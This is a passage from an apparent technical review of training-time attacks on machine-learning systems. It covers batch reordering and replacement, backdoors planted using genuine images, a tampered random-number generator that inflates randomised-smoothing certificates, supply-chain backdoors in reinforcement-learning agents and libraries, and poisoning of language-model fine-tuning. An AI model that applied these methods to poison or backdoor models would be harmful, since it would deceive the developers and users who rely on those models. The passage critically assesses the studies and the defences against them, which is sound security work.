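The main experiments used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a similar set with 100 classes) and AG News, a set of news articles sorted by topic. The table gives test accuracy in per cent for batches of 32, with ranges covering the four ranking patterns. In the "frozen" rows, the attacker replays the data it recorded in the first epoch. In the "redrawn" rows, it works with freshly drawn data every epoch.

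| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.5 | 75.6 | 90.9 |
| Reordering, frozen | 78.2–79.7 | 51.5–54.0 | 90.4–91.8 |
| Reordering, redrawn | 89.4–90.3 | 72.4–74.9 | 90.1–91.0 |
| Reshuffling, frozen | 26.1–31.0 | 18.0–31.4 | 56.5–89.2 |
| Reshuffling, redrawn | 10.6–35.2 | 56.6–62.4 | 49.7–88.5 |

Reordering whole batches reduces the accuracy of image classifiers very little when the data is redrawn each epoch. The classifiers normally trained on a new random crop and rotation of each picture in every epoch, which helps a model generalise. Replaying the first epoch removes that variety, so most of the 12 points lost on CIFAR-10 seem to come from freezing the batches and crops rather than from the order. The text task, which has no crops or rotations, lost almost no accuracy with either replayed or redrawn data.

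The strong result is for reshuffling on images. The CIFAR-10 figures understate the damage because the paper reports each model at its best epoch, which was the first, before the attack began. In almost all later epochs, accuracy was close to random guessing. Reporting the first epoch explains the CIFAR-100 figures less well. One of those models has a training accuracy of 99.8 per cent and a test accuracy of 18 per cent, which would be extraordinary after a single epoch, so the direction of the result deserves more trust than its exact size.

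On text, three of the four patterns lowered performance by 25 to 34 points with frozen data, and the fourth lowered it by less than two. Each figure comes from a single run, and the paper reports a standard deviation of up to 15 points for its language results. Reshuffling probably harms text classifiers, but these numbers are rough.

Shumailov and colleagues also tested an attack on only the tenth epoch, training normally before and after. In the most damaging version, every batch held images of only one class. This wiped out much of the model's progress, and it was still behind more than 90 epochs later. Low-to-high reordering of whole batches in that one epoch left accuracy three per cent lower at epoch 100. The loss of progress is convincing, but the three per cent drop is much less so, because test accuracy on the image tasks has a standard deviation of one to three points anyway.

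### Backdoors made from genuine images

Batch replacement can plant a backdoor without any image containing the trigger entering training. Each update depends only on the batch's average gradient, and very different batches can have nearly the same average. The attacker privately adds the trigger to some images and calculates the update they would cause if given the attacker's chosen label. The attacker then draws 300 random batches of genuine images and supplies the learner with the one whose gradient is closest to that update. The learner takes roughly the step that the poisoned images would have produced.

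The next table shows how often the finished model classified inputs containing the trigger as the attacker's chosen class. The image model was VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10. Figures after ± are standard deviations across target classes.

| Trigger | Batch size | No attack | White-box | Black-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag-like pattern over the whole image | 32 | 10.9% | 91.0 ± 13.0% | 56.3 ± 19.6% |
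| Flag-like pattern over the whole image | 128 | 10.0% | 69.5 ± 20.7% | 68.1 ± 18.6% |
| Nine white lines | 32 | 10.9% | 33.9 ± 7.4% | 17.6 ± 3.7% |
| Fifty commas in a text | 32 | 16.3% | 68.8 ± 23.5% | 58.0 ± 19.9% |
| Fifty commas in a text | 128 | 0.2% | 5.1 ± 1.5% | 3.2 ± 2.3% |

Ordinary poisoning, which puts the trigger in the training images, succeeded more than 99 per cent of the time. Only the white-box attack with the flag-like trigger and small batches came close. The paper's summary compares 91 per cent for the white-box attack with 68 per cent for the black-box attack, but those figures come from different batch sizes. At batch size 32, the black-box attack succeeded 56 per cent of the time. The white-line trigger barely worked without access to the model, and larger batches nearly eliminated the text backdoor. The large deviations also mean that success depended heavily on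 which class the attacker targeted.

### What the attacker must control, and who would notice

The attack code could be in the operating system's file handling, the disk, the data sampler, the storage manager or the code that preloads data. Shumailov and colleagues point out that different parties may control these parts when the model is large.

A comment under *Manipulating a machine-learning method by feeding it doctored training data* (2023), a post on a statistics blog, raised the obvious objection that someone who can change the order of the data should be able to change the data too. A reply gave the counterexample of a harmless-looking software change that fixes the random seed, supposedly for reproducibility. That attacker can choose an order in advance but can't adjust it during training, and is really attacking the random number generator.

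A storage company is perhaps a better example. If its customer checks every photograph against a cryptographic fingerprint, the check will catch altered photographs but not genuine ones that arrive at the wrong time. If the customer makes no such check, the company could poison the data instead, which works better. Ordering attacks are therefore most useful against defenders who protect the contents of their data but not the sequence.

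Other checks would catch the most damaging versions. With ten equally common classes, a random batch of 32 images would all belong to one class about once in 10³¹ times, so counting the labels in each batch would expose the reset attack. A chart of loss per batch would reveal batches sorted by loss, as well as a model stuck at random guessing. Replacement passes the accuracy check, since the white-box flag-like backdoor left accuracy on ordinary images at 78.5 per cent, against 79.6 without it. But replacement uses some examples too often, which a record of every example used could reveal. Reordering intact batches is the hardest to spot and, with redrawn data, the least harmful. A developer could also commit to a shuffled order before training and check that the learner received the data in that order.

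Some harmful orders leave overall accuracy almost unchanged. *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness* (Ganesh, Chang and colleagues, 2023) trained small networks on tasks such as predicting income and compared error rates for women and men. Across 50 runs, the gap between the groups varied widely with the data order but hardly at all with the initial parameters. Choosing the order for one epoch was enough to control the accuracy for each group with little effect on overall accuracy, even when the training included measures against bias. An operator would have to measure accuracy separately for each group to notice. The most recent updates had the most influence, so an attacker needs control near the end of training, and a final epoch in an order the attacker didn't choose should undo much of the damage.

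### Later tests, including language models

No one appears to have published an attempt to reproduce the 2021 experiments. The closest recent attack does much less harm. In *Let the Neurons Die*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tried to disable a network's units by choosing which 100 of 60,000 handwritten digits it trained on first. After five epochs, accuracy was 95.04 per cent, compared with 95.93 per cent without the attack. They ran each condition once, and choosing 50 digits did less harm than choosing 20, so chance may account for part of the difference.

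The ranking also required a lot of computation. At each position, the attacker tested every unused digit in a pool of 5,000, replaying all the earlier choices each time. Done exactly as described, that takes about 25 million updates, while the victim processes only 300,000 examples in its five epochs. Saving the model after each choice would cut the total to about half a million updates, which is still a lot for an effect of less than one percentage point.

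LeDoux (2026), in *The Order Is The Message*, found a far larger effect in a small transformer. The model had to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 9,973, and it trained on 0.3 per cent of the possible pairs. When LeDoux reshuffled the examples every epoch, the model reached a test accuracy of 0.30 per cent after 5,000 epochs. With either of two orders that stayed the same in every epoch, one of them an arbitrary shuffle, it reached 99.5 per cent within 659 epochs. When LeDoux sorted the examples by their answers, the model stayed at chance and did not memorise its training data.

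This result shows that rescaling across a batch can't be the only reason a harmful order damages training. The ResNets in the image experiments contain layers that rescale each example using statistics of the whole batch, so a batch of unusual examples could distort the rescaling. LeDoux's transformer rescales each example separately, and a sorted order still ruined it.

LeDoux argues that ordering can evade checks on individual examples and on single batches. The harmful order in this experiment would not evade a check on single batches, because each sorted batch of 256 contained only eight or nine different answers, compared with about 250 in a random batch. The task was also chosen so that the data alone gave too little to learn from. On an easier version with far denser data, ordinary shuffling also worked, and fixed orders made learning only about 20 per cent faster.

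Language-model pretraining is closer to the easier version, and the measured effects are small. Rukhovich and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 model on English and Russian and changed which language was weighted toward the start of training, while keeping the total amount of each the same. The largest reported change was 0.035, on a loss of 3.44. The two-order formula correctly predicted the direction of the changes at three of four checkpoints. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) compared random order with three orders based on linguistic difficulty in Pythia, a family of open language models, and found that differences in training stability were smaller in larger models. In *Beyond Random Sampling* (2025), an ordered curriculum beat a random shuffle of the same selected text, so order can matter in pretraining.

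None of those researchers was looking for the worst order, so their results can't rule out a harmful one. The 2021 method would need changes because it records the data for an epoch, and developers usually train large language models on most of their text only once. An attacker would have to read the data ahead of time from storage, then find a surrogate whose ranking still applied to a much larger model. *Estimating the Effects of Sample Training Orders for Large Language Models* (2025) uses saved results from one reference run to estimate the model that a new order would produce. An attacker might use this to avoid a full retraining for every candidate order, but it requires the model's checkpoints, which a black-box attacker doesn't have.

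Fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model, gives the attacker fewer examples to rank, but the available tests change the data as well as its order. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) moved poisoned examples to different points in the fine-tuning of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model. Twenty were enough for the attack to succeed when placed at the beginning but not at the end, and the attack worked best when the poisoned examples were spread evenly. This is evidence against any simple rule that the latest examples matter most.

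The attack most similar to batch replacement uses only harmless examples. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) describes 2024 work by He and colleagues, who selected harmless examples whose gradients or internal representations resembled those of harmful ones. Fine-tuning on these examples weakened the model's safety training. The attacker needs to control which examples the developer uses, but not their order.

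## Tampered random numbers

Learning systems use random numbers to shuffle data, set a model's initial parameters, choose how to crop and rotate training images, and add the noise that hides individual records in privacy-protecting statistics. An attacker who controls the source of these numbers can interfere with all of these steps without touching the data or the learning algorithm.

### Why developers trust the generator

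Most of these numbers come from a pseudorandom number generator, which takes a starting number, the seed, and repeats a fixed calculation whose results only look random. The same seed always gives the same sequence, which lets engineers repeat an experiment exactly. They rarely call the generator themselves, because a software library does it for them. *Statistical Quality and Reproducibility of Pseudorandom Number Generators in Machine Learning technologies* (Antunes, 2025) lists a different algorithm for each of three popular libraries: the Mersenne Twister in PyTorch, Philox in TensorFlow and PCG in NumPy.

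Antunes put 896 sequences from each generator through BigCrush, a demanding set of statistical tests. About 30 per cent of the PCG and Philox sequences failed at least one test, although the inventors of both generators had claimed that they pass. Chance probably explains these failures. By Antunes's count, BigCrush includes about 160 tests, and a perfect generator would fail each with probability 0.002, so it would average 0.32 failures per sequence, the same as NumPy's version of PCG.

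The original Mersenne Twister program and PyTorch's version fail the same two tests every time, but NumPy's version consistently fails only one of them. Antunes could not explain the difference. *Reproducibility, energy efficiency and performance of pseudorandom number generators in machine learning* (2024) also found that the same seed can produce different numbers in different libraries, so an engineer can't check one library simply by repeating the calculation in another.

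### How randomised smoothing certifies an answer

Image classifiers can make mistakes on pictures that somebody has altered too slightly for a person to notice. Suppose the delivery robot's camera software labels an object as a person, and the owner wants to know how much the picture could change before the label did. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, gave a method with a mathematical guarantee:

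1. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, and record the model's answer.
2. Repeat this thousands of times with fresh noise, and take the most common answer.
3. From the counts, calculate p, a cautious lower estimate of how often the model gives that answer under noise.
4. If p is above one half, certify that the answer stays the same for any change to the picture smaller than R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

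The function Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values, where black is 0 and white is 1. A change of size 1 could turn one pixel value from black to white, or shift 1,000 pixel values by 8 levels out of 255 each. With σ = 0.5, the radius depends on p as follows.

| p | Certified radius R |
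|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0.01 |
| 0.90 | 0.64 |
| 0.99 | 1.16 |
| 0.999 | 1.55 |

The proof makes no assumptions about how the model works, so it holds even for the worst possible model and applies to very large networks. If the model gives an answer with probability p under noise, then moving the picture by a distance d cannot reduce that probability below Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ). The probability therefore stays above one half as long as d is less than σΦ⁻¹(p). On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues certified correct answers for 49 per cent of test images at a radius of 0.5 and 12 per cent at a radius of 3.

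However, the proof assumes that the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ. Suppose the boundary between two answers is flat and the picture lies at a distance t from it. If the noise is as assumed, p is Φ(t/σ) and the formula correctly gives R = t. If the noise has only half the stated standard deviation, p rises to Φ(2t/σ) and the formula gives R = 2t. A picture with a true radius of 0.64 would then get a certificate for 1.28, though neither the picture nor the model has changed.

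Lopsided noise can do more harm. If it moves every noisy copy a further distance m away from the boundary, the formula gives a radius of t + m. For a picture 0.01 from the boundary, an m of 0.5 would make the certified radius 51 times the true distance. Noise that moves the copies towards the boundary would shrink the radius or leave the owner with no certificate.

### The attack on the noise

Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023) tested this weakness in *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*. Their victim uses a model where safety or security matters and relies on randomised smoothing to decide which answers to trust. The attacker controls only the random number generator. The attacker can inflate the radius to make the victim trust an answer that a small change to the picture would reverse. The attacker can also reduce it to make the victim waste computation on more samples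 or give up on a correct answer.

The first attack replaced the Gaussian noise with noise of a different shape. Later attacks made smaller changes inside NumPy's default generator, so that its Gaussian noise leaned to one side, bunched too closely around zero or spread too evenly. The tests used 500 images from CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.25, and certified each image using 10,000 noisy copies. The table compares the strongest and weakest versions of each change inside the generator. Its last column gives the results of the frequency test, which checks whether a stream of bits has about as many ones as zeros. Each stream was a million bits long, and an unaltered generator passed 991 times out of 1,000.

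| Altered noise | Version | Images with a radius over 1.5 times the honest one | Largest ratio | Frequency tests passed, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leans to one side | Strongest | 28% | 81 | 0 |
| Leans to one side | Weakest | 9% | 18 | 299 |
| Bunched around zero | Strongest | 26% | 41 | 0 |
| Bunched around zero | Weakest | 7% | 6 | 309 |
| Spread too evenly | Strongest | 4% | 2.1 | 0 |
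| Spread too evenly | Weakest | Under 1% | 1.95 | 0 |

The percentages cover images to which the model gave the same answer with and without the attack. To estimate the risk, Dahiya and colleagues cite an earlier ImageNet result from Cohen and colleagues. The chance of finding a change that fools the model was 17 per cent within 1.5 times the certified radius and 53 per cent within twice the radius. The strongest lopsided noise more than doubled the certified radius for 18 per cent of images, so a substantial minority of certificates became unreliable.

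The factor of 81 is less alarming than it sounds, because only an image whose certificate was already almost worthless could show such an increase. With 10,000 noisy copies and the paper's other settings, the method can't certify a radius above about 0.80, even if the model gives the same answer every time. An image whose radius grew 81-fold must therefore have had a radius below 0.01 before the attack, roughly a change of two or three levels in a single pixel value.

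### Which tests missed it

The paper's introduction reports results from two versions of the attack together. One version reached the factor of 81, and the other did not fail the randomness tests from NIST, the US standards institute. The version that reached 81 failed NIST's frequency test every time at a million bits. It also cut correct answers from 374 to 314 out of 500, which an owner who knew the model's usual accuracy would probably notice.

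Only the weakest lopsided and bunched versions escaped the tests, and only on short streams. NIST recommends at least 100 bits for the three most effective tests, but the pass rates for these two versions dropped clearly only above 100,000 bits. This is a weakness in the guidance, because an engineer could follow it and miss a generator that overstates some radii by a factor of 18.

Longer streams are easy to obtain. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so adding noise to it 10,000 times takes about 30 million random numbers, or two billion bits. Certifying one image uses about 2,000 times as many bits as one of the longer tests. Dahiya and colleagues point out that the full suite takes hours to run, which makes it impractical to repeat continuously, but the frequency test is faster because it only counts ones and zeros.

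Defenders can also test the finished noise rather than the bits used to generate it. A standard test for Gaussian data, run on 5,000 values, caught every lopsided and bunched version except the weakest bunched one. When six such tests were each repeated 1,000 times, samples of 100,000 values were enough for every test to detect every altered generator. One of the six also rejected the unaltered generator at that size, so a failure would not prove tampering.

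Statistical testing has a theoretical limit too. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that tampering with a learner's random numbers alone can hide a backdoor that no efficient test will find, provided a standard cryptographic assumption holds. The proof covers two simple types of model, not today's deep networks. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (Collins, Cumberland and colleagues, 2026) reports building one of these backdoors with ordinary numerical software and detecting no difference from a clean model, though it does not try to reproduce the proof.

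### Who could control the generator

Dahiya and colleagues acknowledge that access to the generator is a strong assumption, but they cite a precedent in which the US National Security Agency pushed for a weakened generator, Dual EC DRBG, to be included in an official standard. The security company RSA then made it the default in a cryptographic library. Researchers had raised concerns by 2005. NIST removed the generator in a draft revision of the standard in April 2014, according to its list of announcements, *Random Bit Generation RBG*.

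In that case a powerful state agency was attacking encryption. As with altered rewards, an attacker who can change the random number generator in a machine learning library could often do more direct harm by changing the rest of the library's code. Tampering with the generator makes most sense against a victim who checks the model and data carefully but takes random numbers from a cloud provider or hardware device.

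An inflated certificate also does little damage until somebody alters a picture to exploit it. So the attacker must influence both the random numbers and the model's inputs, or have an accomplice who can influence the inputs. Dahiya and colleagues describe randomised smoothing as heavily used in practice, but they name no product that depends on it.

### When an attacker can see the sample

Even when nobody tampers with the random numbers, an attacker may be able to skew a random sample. Suppose the delivery company keeps a random sample of the delivery times that customers report and uses it to estimate the median. One person submits many false reports and can see which ones the company keeps. *The Adversarial Robustness of Sampling* (Ben-Eliezer and Yogev, 2019) studies this as a game in which the adversary sees the current sample before choosing each new item.

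If the reports can be any number between 0 and 1, the adversary can always win against a company that keeps each report with a fixed probability. The adversary first sends 0.5. If the company keeps a report, the adversary sends a higher number next, and if the company discards it, the adversary sends a lower one. Each new number is the midpoint of the remaining range.

| Report | Kept? | Remaining range |
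|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | No | 0 to 0.5 |
| 0.25 | Yes | 0.25 to 0.5 |
| 0.375 | No | 0.25 to 0.375 |
| 0.3125 | Yes | 0.3125 to 0.375 |

Although the random choices were fair, every kept report is lower than every discarded one, so the sample contains only the smallest values and its median is far too low.

Ben-Eliezer and Yogev call this attack "theoretical only" because each report needs one more binary digit than the last. A million reports would need numbers a million digits long. When the possible values are limited, a large enough sample stays representative whatever the adversary does. For reservoir sampling, which keeps a fixed number of items, a sufficient sample size is

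k = 2 (ln |𝓡| + ln(2/δ)) / ε²

Here |𝓡| is the number of groups whose share of the data must be estimated from the sample, ε is the largest acceptable error in any share, and δ is the acceptable chance of failure. Suppose a delivery time can take any of a million values, and the company wants to know, for each value, what share of deliveries took no longer than that. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, about 3,800 reports are enough. If nobody could react to the sample, about 265 would be enough, by a standard inequality.

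The safe sample is roughly 14 times as large, but it grows slowly as the number of possible values increases. With 2⁶⁴ possible values, the formula gives about 9,900. The result does not depend on the number of reports submitted. For data fixed in advance, the corresponding formula replaces ln |𝓡| with the VC dimension, a measure of how complicated the collection of groups is. In this example, the VC dimension is 1.

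Ben-Eliezer and Yogev also prove that some increase is unavoidable, but their proof applies only when the range of possible values is enormous, about 10⁴⁹⁷ different values for a million reports. Ordinary delivery times take far fewer values, so the result is mostly reassuring for estimates of medians or proportions. It offers little reassurance about neural networks, because treating each possible setting of a network with a million 32-bit parameters as a separate group would make ln |𝓡| about 22 million, and the formula would then require billions of examples.

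*Adversarial Laws of Large Numbers and Optimal Regret in Online Classification* (Alon, Ben-Eliezer and colleagues, 2021) later showed that such a guarantee is possible exactly when the collection of groups has a finite Littlestone dimension. This dimension is the number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best learner that predicts one item at a time. When it is finite, the upper bound on the sample size has the same form as the ordinary one, with the Littlestone dimension in place of the VC dimension (*Robust Streaming, Sampling, and a Perspective on Online Learning*, 2023). For limits on delivery time, the Littlestone dimension is about log₂ of the number of possible values, because the adversary can force one mistake each time it halves the range.

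All these guarantees assume the adversary cannot predict which items the company will keep next. Someone who knows the generator's seed could time false reports to match the company's choices, and a larger sample would not help.

The dependence between samples and later data can also arise without an attacker. Woodruff and Zhou (2026), in *The Adversarial Robustness of Sketching and Streaming Algorithms*, give the example of a recommendation system, whose suggestions affect what people choose and so what data it receives next. They also show that some other compact summaries of data are much harder to protect than samples, particularly when the data includes deletions.

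### Standards and libraries since 2023

Dahiya and colleagues asked NIST to update its guidance for machine learning. NIST had already decided in April 2022, for a different reason, to revise its test suite for random number generators and to reject the suite's use for assessing cryptographic generators (NIST, 2022). The suite's documentation, *A Statistical Test Suite for Random and Pseudorandom Number Generators* (Bassham, Rukhin and colleagues, 2010), warns that no set of statistical tests can certify a generator for a particular use.

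The revision has been slow. NIST's list of announcements, updated in December 2025, includes no draft, and in April 2026 NIST was still offering the 2010 version. *Testing the Tests* (Riesinger and Fuß, 2025) identifies imprecise probability constants, errors in worked examples and inconsistencies in the descriptions of the tests.

NIST has made more progress on how to build generators. Its *Recommendation for Random Bit Generator Constructions* (2025) completed a series of standards that NIST says supports both cryptographic and non-cryptographic uses. NIST is also revising an earlier part of the series and invited comments until November 2025 (*Random Number Generation Using DRBGs*). The revision was still under way in April 2026, according to the programme for a talk at the ICMC conference, *NIST Update on SP 800-90A (DRBGs)* (2026).

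The machine learning libraries do not appear to have changed in response to the attack. According to Antunes's 2025 study, NumPy still used PCG by default, the family of generators that Dahiya and colleagues altered. Switching to a NIST-approved generator, which uses a hash function or block cipher, would make the numbers harder to predict. But an attacker could still tamper with the separate step that turns the generator's bits into Gaussian noise.

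## Compromised software in the training process

The reward attack in the 2022 paper works only if malware is already running inside the training system. In an appendix, Li and colleagues propose a way to get it there. The attacker overwrites some of a neural network's parameters with the malware's bytes, and the victim brings that network into the training system. The malware then analyses the connection between the simulator and the learner, adapts to it, intercepts the rewards and passes on altered ones.

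Nobody carried out this intrusion for the paper. A program hidden in a network's parameters does nothing until another program extracts the bytes and runs them, and the appendix doesn't explain what that other program would be.

Li and colleagues argue that an intruder must know how the simulator, or another component, is built and operates in order to control it, but does not need this knowledge to alter rewards. This is their reply to the objection that an intruder with such access could do more harm by simpler means. They alter rewards rather than states or actions because a reward is a single number.

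This answer is reasonable if the alternative is taking over the simulator, but less convincing if it is cruder sabotage, such as overwriting the policy, which requires almost no understanding of the system. It also understates what the reward attack requires, since the malware must use its second stage to learn how the simulator and the learner communicate. Three later studies give a better idea of what attackers could do with less access or less knowledge.

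### An opponent that loses on purpose

*Fox in the Henhouse* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar objection to most earlier research on backdoors in RL. They argue that an attacker who can already rewrite the victim's rewards or observations hardly needs a backdoor. Their own attacker supplies an agent that the victim trains with or against, and doesn't break into anything. Many RL agents learn this way, and developers can download the other agents ready-made. The supplied agent sees only what any player would see and makes only legal moves.

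In the attack called SCAB, short for supply-chain backdoor, the downloaded agent usually plays to win. Occasionally it stands still for four steps, which is the trigger. If the victim happens to respond with the moves the attacker wants, the agent starts losing deliberately. If the victim loses one point by responding this way and the agent then gives away three, the victim gains two points overall, so it learns to respond that way again. After training, any opponent who knows the trigger can use it.

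For a delivery robot, the downloaded agent might be a rival vehicle in the simulator. The rival pauses at a junction, and if the robot stops too, the rival keeps out of its way for the rest of the trip. The robot's parcels then arrive sooner, so its reward log is accurate, and an owner who checked it against the deliveries would find nothing wrong.

Liu and colleagues tested SCAB on three Atari games, using two standard RL algorithms and two types of network, one with a memory of earlier play and one that saw only the last ten frames. The table gives the results for one algorithm. The last three columns show the victim's average score when its opponent spends 0, 10 or 30 per cent of the game on the trigger.

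| Game | Network | Trigger works | Score, no triggers | Score, 10% | Score, 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | Without memory | 34.4% | 15.3 | 12.5 | 9.4 |
| Pong | With memory | 48.0% | 14.1 | 7.5 | 3.7 |
| Boxing | Without memory | 35.0% | 87.6 | 69.4 | 57.1 |
| Boxing | With memory | 91.3% | 82.6 | 67.9 | 13.1 |
| Surround | Without memory | 67.3% | 8.9 | 7.8 | 5.0 |
| Surround | With memory | 83.2% | 9.0 | 4.5 | 0.7 |

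The paper's summary gives peak results, with the trigger working more than 90 per cent of the time and the victim's score falling by 80 per cent. Across all 12 combinations of game, algorithm and network, the trigger's median success rate was about 51 per cent, and only one combination exceeded 90 per cent. The largest falls in score required an opponent that used the trigger for nearly a third of the game. Networks with memory were more vulnerable, probably because they are better at connecting a move with a much later reward.

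Even so, SCAB achieved a lot with very little access. In Boxing, an older method in which the attacker fully controls the victim's training produced a trigger that worked 93.6 per cent of the time, barely more than SCAB's 91.3 per cent. Training the victim against a variety of opponents didn't prevent the attack. A further 128,000 steps of training against honest opponents reduced the trigger's success rate in Surround only from 83.2 to 69.5 per cent.

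The evidence for stealth is mixed. Liu and colleagues find little difference between training charts for Pong with and without the attack. But at the strength used in the table, the attack lowered the score of the Pong network without memory against an honest opponent from 18.9 to 15.3. An owner who knew what score to expect might investigate. A weaker version, which used the trigger a third as often, left the score at 18.8 and worked 33.4 per cent of the time, almost as often as the stronger version.

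The paper describes this strength as 3 per cent data corruption, which may understate the attack, because the 3 per cent is the probability that the agent starts a trigger. If the agent makes that random choice at every step of ordinary play, the four-step triggers alone could take up almost a tenth of the game, and any deliberate losing would add to that.

The downloaded package would also have to contain extra code, which might look odd to anyone who opened it. The code is needed because the agent has to keep track of its own score and switch between playing to win and playing to lose, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge takes more than an ordinary neural network.

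It is harder to judge how many developers are exposed. The paper cites 2.6 billion downloads of pretrained models from Hugging Face, a website for sharing them, but that figure covers models of every kind. It doesn't measure how often developers train an important system against a stranger's agent.

### A tampered component

*Beyond Training-time Poisoning* (Vyas, Caron and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker much closer to the position that the 2022 paper imagines. RL programs usually store the agent's experience in a rollout buffer until the algorithm is ready to learn from it. Developers tend to take this component from a public library and leave it unchanged, because small changes can spoil training. In the TrojanentRL attack, the library supplies a malicious buffer that alters rewards and observations when a trigger appears on the screen. The victim installs the buffer, so the attacker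 never enters the victim's system.

Every model that the victim trains with this buffer acquires the backdoor, including one retrained from scratch. Vyas and colleagues conclude that the attack defeats every defence based on retraining. They base this on argument, not experiment, and assume that the victim keeps using the same buffer. Retraining with a clean copy of the buffer would remove the backdoor.

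In the paper's second attack, InfrectroRL, the attacker edits the parameters of a model after it has been trained and uploads it again under a similar name. The edit takes minutes of computation and needs no training data. The next table compares the two attacks on six Atari games. "Score lost" is how far the agent's score fell when the trigger appeared, and "chosen move" is how often the agent then made the move the attacker wanted.

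| Game | Tampered buffer: score lost | Tampered buffer: chosen move | Edited model: score lost | Edited model: chosen move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 100% | 97% | 100% | 99% |
| Breakout | 41% | 30% | 99% | 100% |
| Qbert | 71% | 31% | 100% | 100% |
| Space Invaders | 78% | 23% | 73% | 100% |
| Seaquest | 99% | 97% | 98% | 100% |
| Beam Rider | 92% | 100% | 76% | 100% |

In Breakout, Qbert and Space Invaders, the tampered buffer gave the attacker little control. The usual versions of these games have four to six possible moves, so an agent choosing at random would make any given move 17 to 25 per cent of the time. The trigger seems to have confused those agents more than it directed them. Editing the finished model, by contrast, gave the attacker almost complete control in all six games.

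When the trigger was absent, agents trained with the tampered buffer kept 76 to 100 per cent of the normal score, and the edited models kept 85 to 100 per cent. An owner might notice the lowest scores, but only with a clean model for comparison.

Two existing defences also failed against the edited models. In Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, both defences restored the scores of agents with an older type of backdoor to about 20, but agents attacked with InfrectroRL stayed at about −20.

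These results support the objection to the reward attack. An intruder who can write to the finished model gains more control by editing it for a few minutes than by interfering with the whole of training. The advantage of tampering with a component is that the effect persists. One malicious buffer in a popular library could affect many victims every time they trained a new model.

### Noise near the end of training

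*(A)iSpy* (Rahaman, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on the runtime, the software that carries out a model's calculations on particular hardware. Runtimes accept extensions from other companies and developers so that models can run on many kinds of chip. A malicious extension can read and change the gradients and parameters during training, with no more privileges than an ordinary program. How much it can reach depends on the runtime.

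One of their attacks adds random noise to the gradients, but only once the model has largely finished learning. By then the true gradients are too small to correct the disturbance, so the model settles at a slightly lower accuracy. The researchers tested this on three networks and three image datasets, with three training runs for each combination. Accuracy changed as follows.

| Images | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 |
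|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.7% → 94.6% | 94.4% → 94.1% | 91.8% → 89.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 77.8% → 76.0% | 78.1% → 75.8% | 70.8% → 68.0% |
| ImageNet | 65.8% → 64.9% | 69.6% → 69.1% | 67.2% → 65.7% |

The average loss was 1.4 percentage points. In five of the nine combinations it was more than one point, well beyond the variation between clean runs. The loss of 0.1 points for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 could easily be due to chance. The noise began between 53 and 87 per cent of the way through training, depending on the combination.

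This attack weakens Li and colleagues' reply about the attacker's knowledge. The extension has no access to the training data, the network's design or the training settings, and it needs neither the policy nor a record of experience, so it requires no more knowledge than the reward attack. However, the nine results may overstate how well it works, because Rahaman and colleagues chose the strength of the noise and the rule for starting it separately for different combinations. An attacker who knew nothing about the network couldn't have done that.

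An owner who trained the model only once would probably blame the settings for a drop of one or two points, but training it again with different software could reveal the difference. The gradients would give an even clearer warning. The noise is tiny compared with the gradients at the start of training, but by the paper's own formula and settings, in eight of the nine combinations it begins at more than ten times the normal spread of the gradient's entries at that stage. A chart of the gradient's size just before each update would therefore show a sudden jump, although the paper describes the noise as indistinguishable from normal variation.

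Rahaman and colleagues also report that five malware scanners did not flag the extension. They explain that the scanners' public rules don't cover this kind of program, so the result reflects gaps in the rules more than how hard the extension is to detect.

An attacker in the same position can do much more damage. The extension changed the sign of 25 parameters in a trained ResNet-50 and reduced its accuracy on ImageNet from 89.0 to 0.5 per cent. A drop that large would be obvious, so an attacker who wants to remain in place has to accept a much smaller effect.

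A backdoor partly avoids this trade-off. In another experiment, an accomplice slipped a single marked image into the training data, and the extension made the model learn from it far more strongly than from any other image. The backdoor worked at least 90 per cent of the time on all three networks. Without the extension, it worked less than 2 per cent of the time on ResNet-50 and VGG-16, the two networks for which the paper gives separate figures. However, the attack requires access to both the software and the data.

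### Intrusions outside the laboratory

Attackers have delivered malicious code to machine learning developers. PyTorch (2022) confirmed that people who installed the experimental nightly version of its library on Linux between 25 and 30 December that year may have received a malicious package. The attacker had uploaded a package called torchtriton to PyPI, the main public repository for Python software. PyTorch distributed a genuine package with the same name from its own repository, but the installer gave priority to PyPI.

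The malicious program ran only if the user's code loaded the package, which PyTorch says did not happen by default. The security company Wiz (2022) reports that the program collected system information and files and sent them to an outside address. The person who uploaded the package claimed to have meant no harm and to have deleted the data. PyTorch learned of the package on 30 December, about five days after the first affected installations. The case shows that the delivery route works, but the program is not known to have changed what any model learned.

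A case at ByteDance, TikTok's owner, comes closer to interference with learning. In November 2024, Chinese media reported that the company was suing a former doctoral intern for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million. According to TechNode (2024), ByteDance claims that the intern, unhappy with how resources were allocated, tampered with code during a model-training project in June and July. The company dismissed the intern in August. It says the tampering disrupted a research project but no official ones, and it rejected rumours that the incident had affected thousands of processors and cost millions of dollars, according to Digital Watch's *ByteDance sues former intern for $1.1 Million*.

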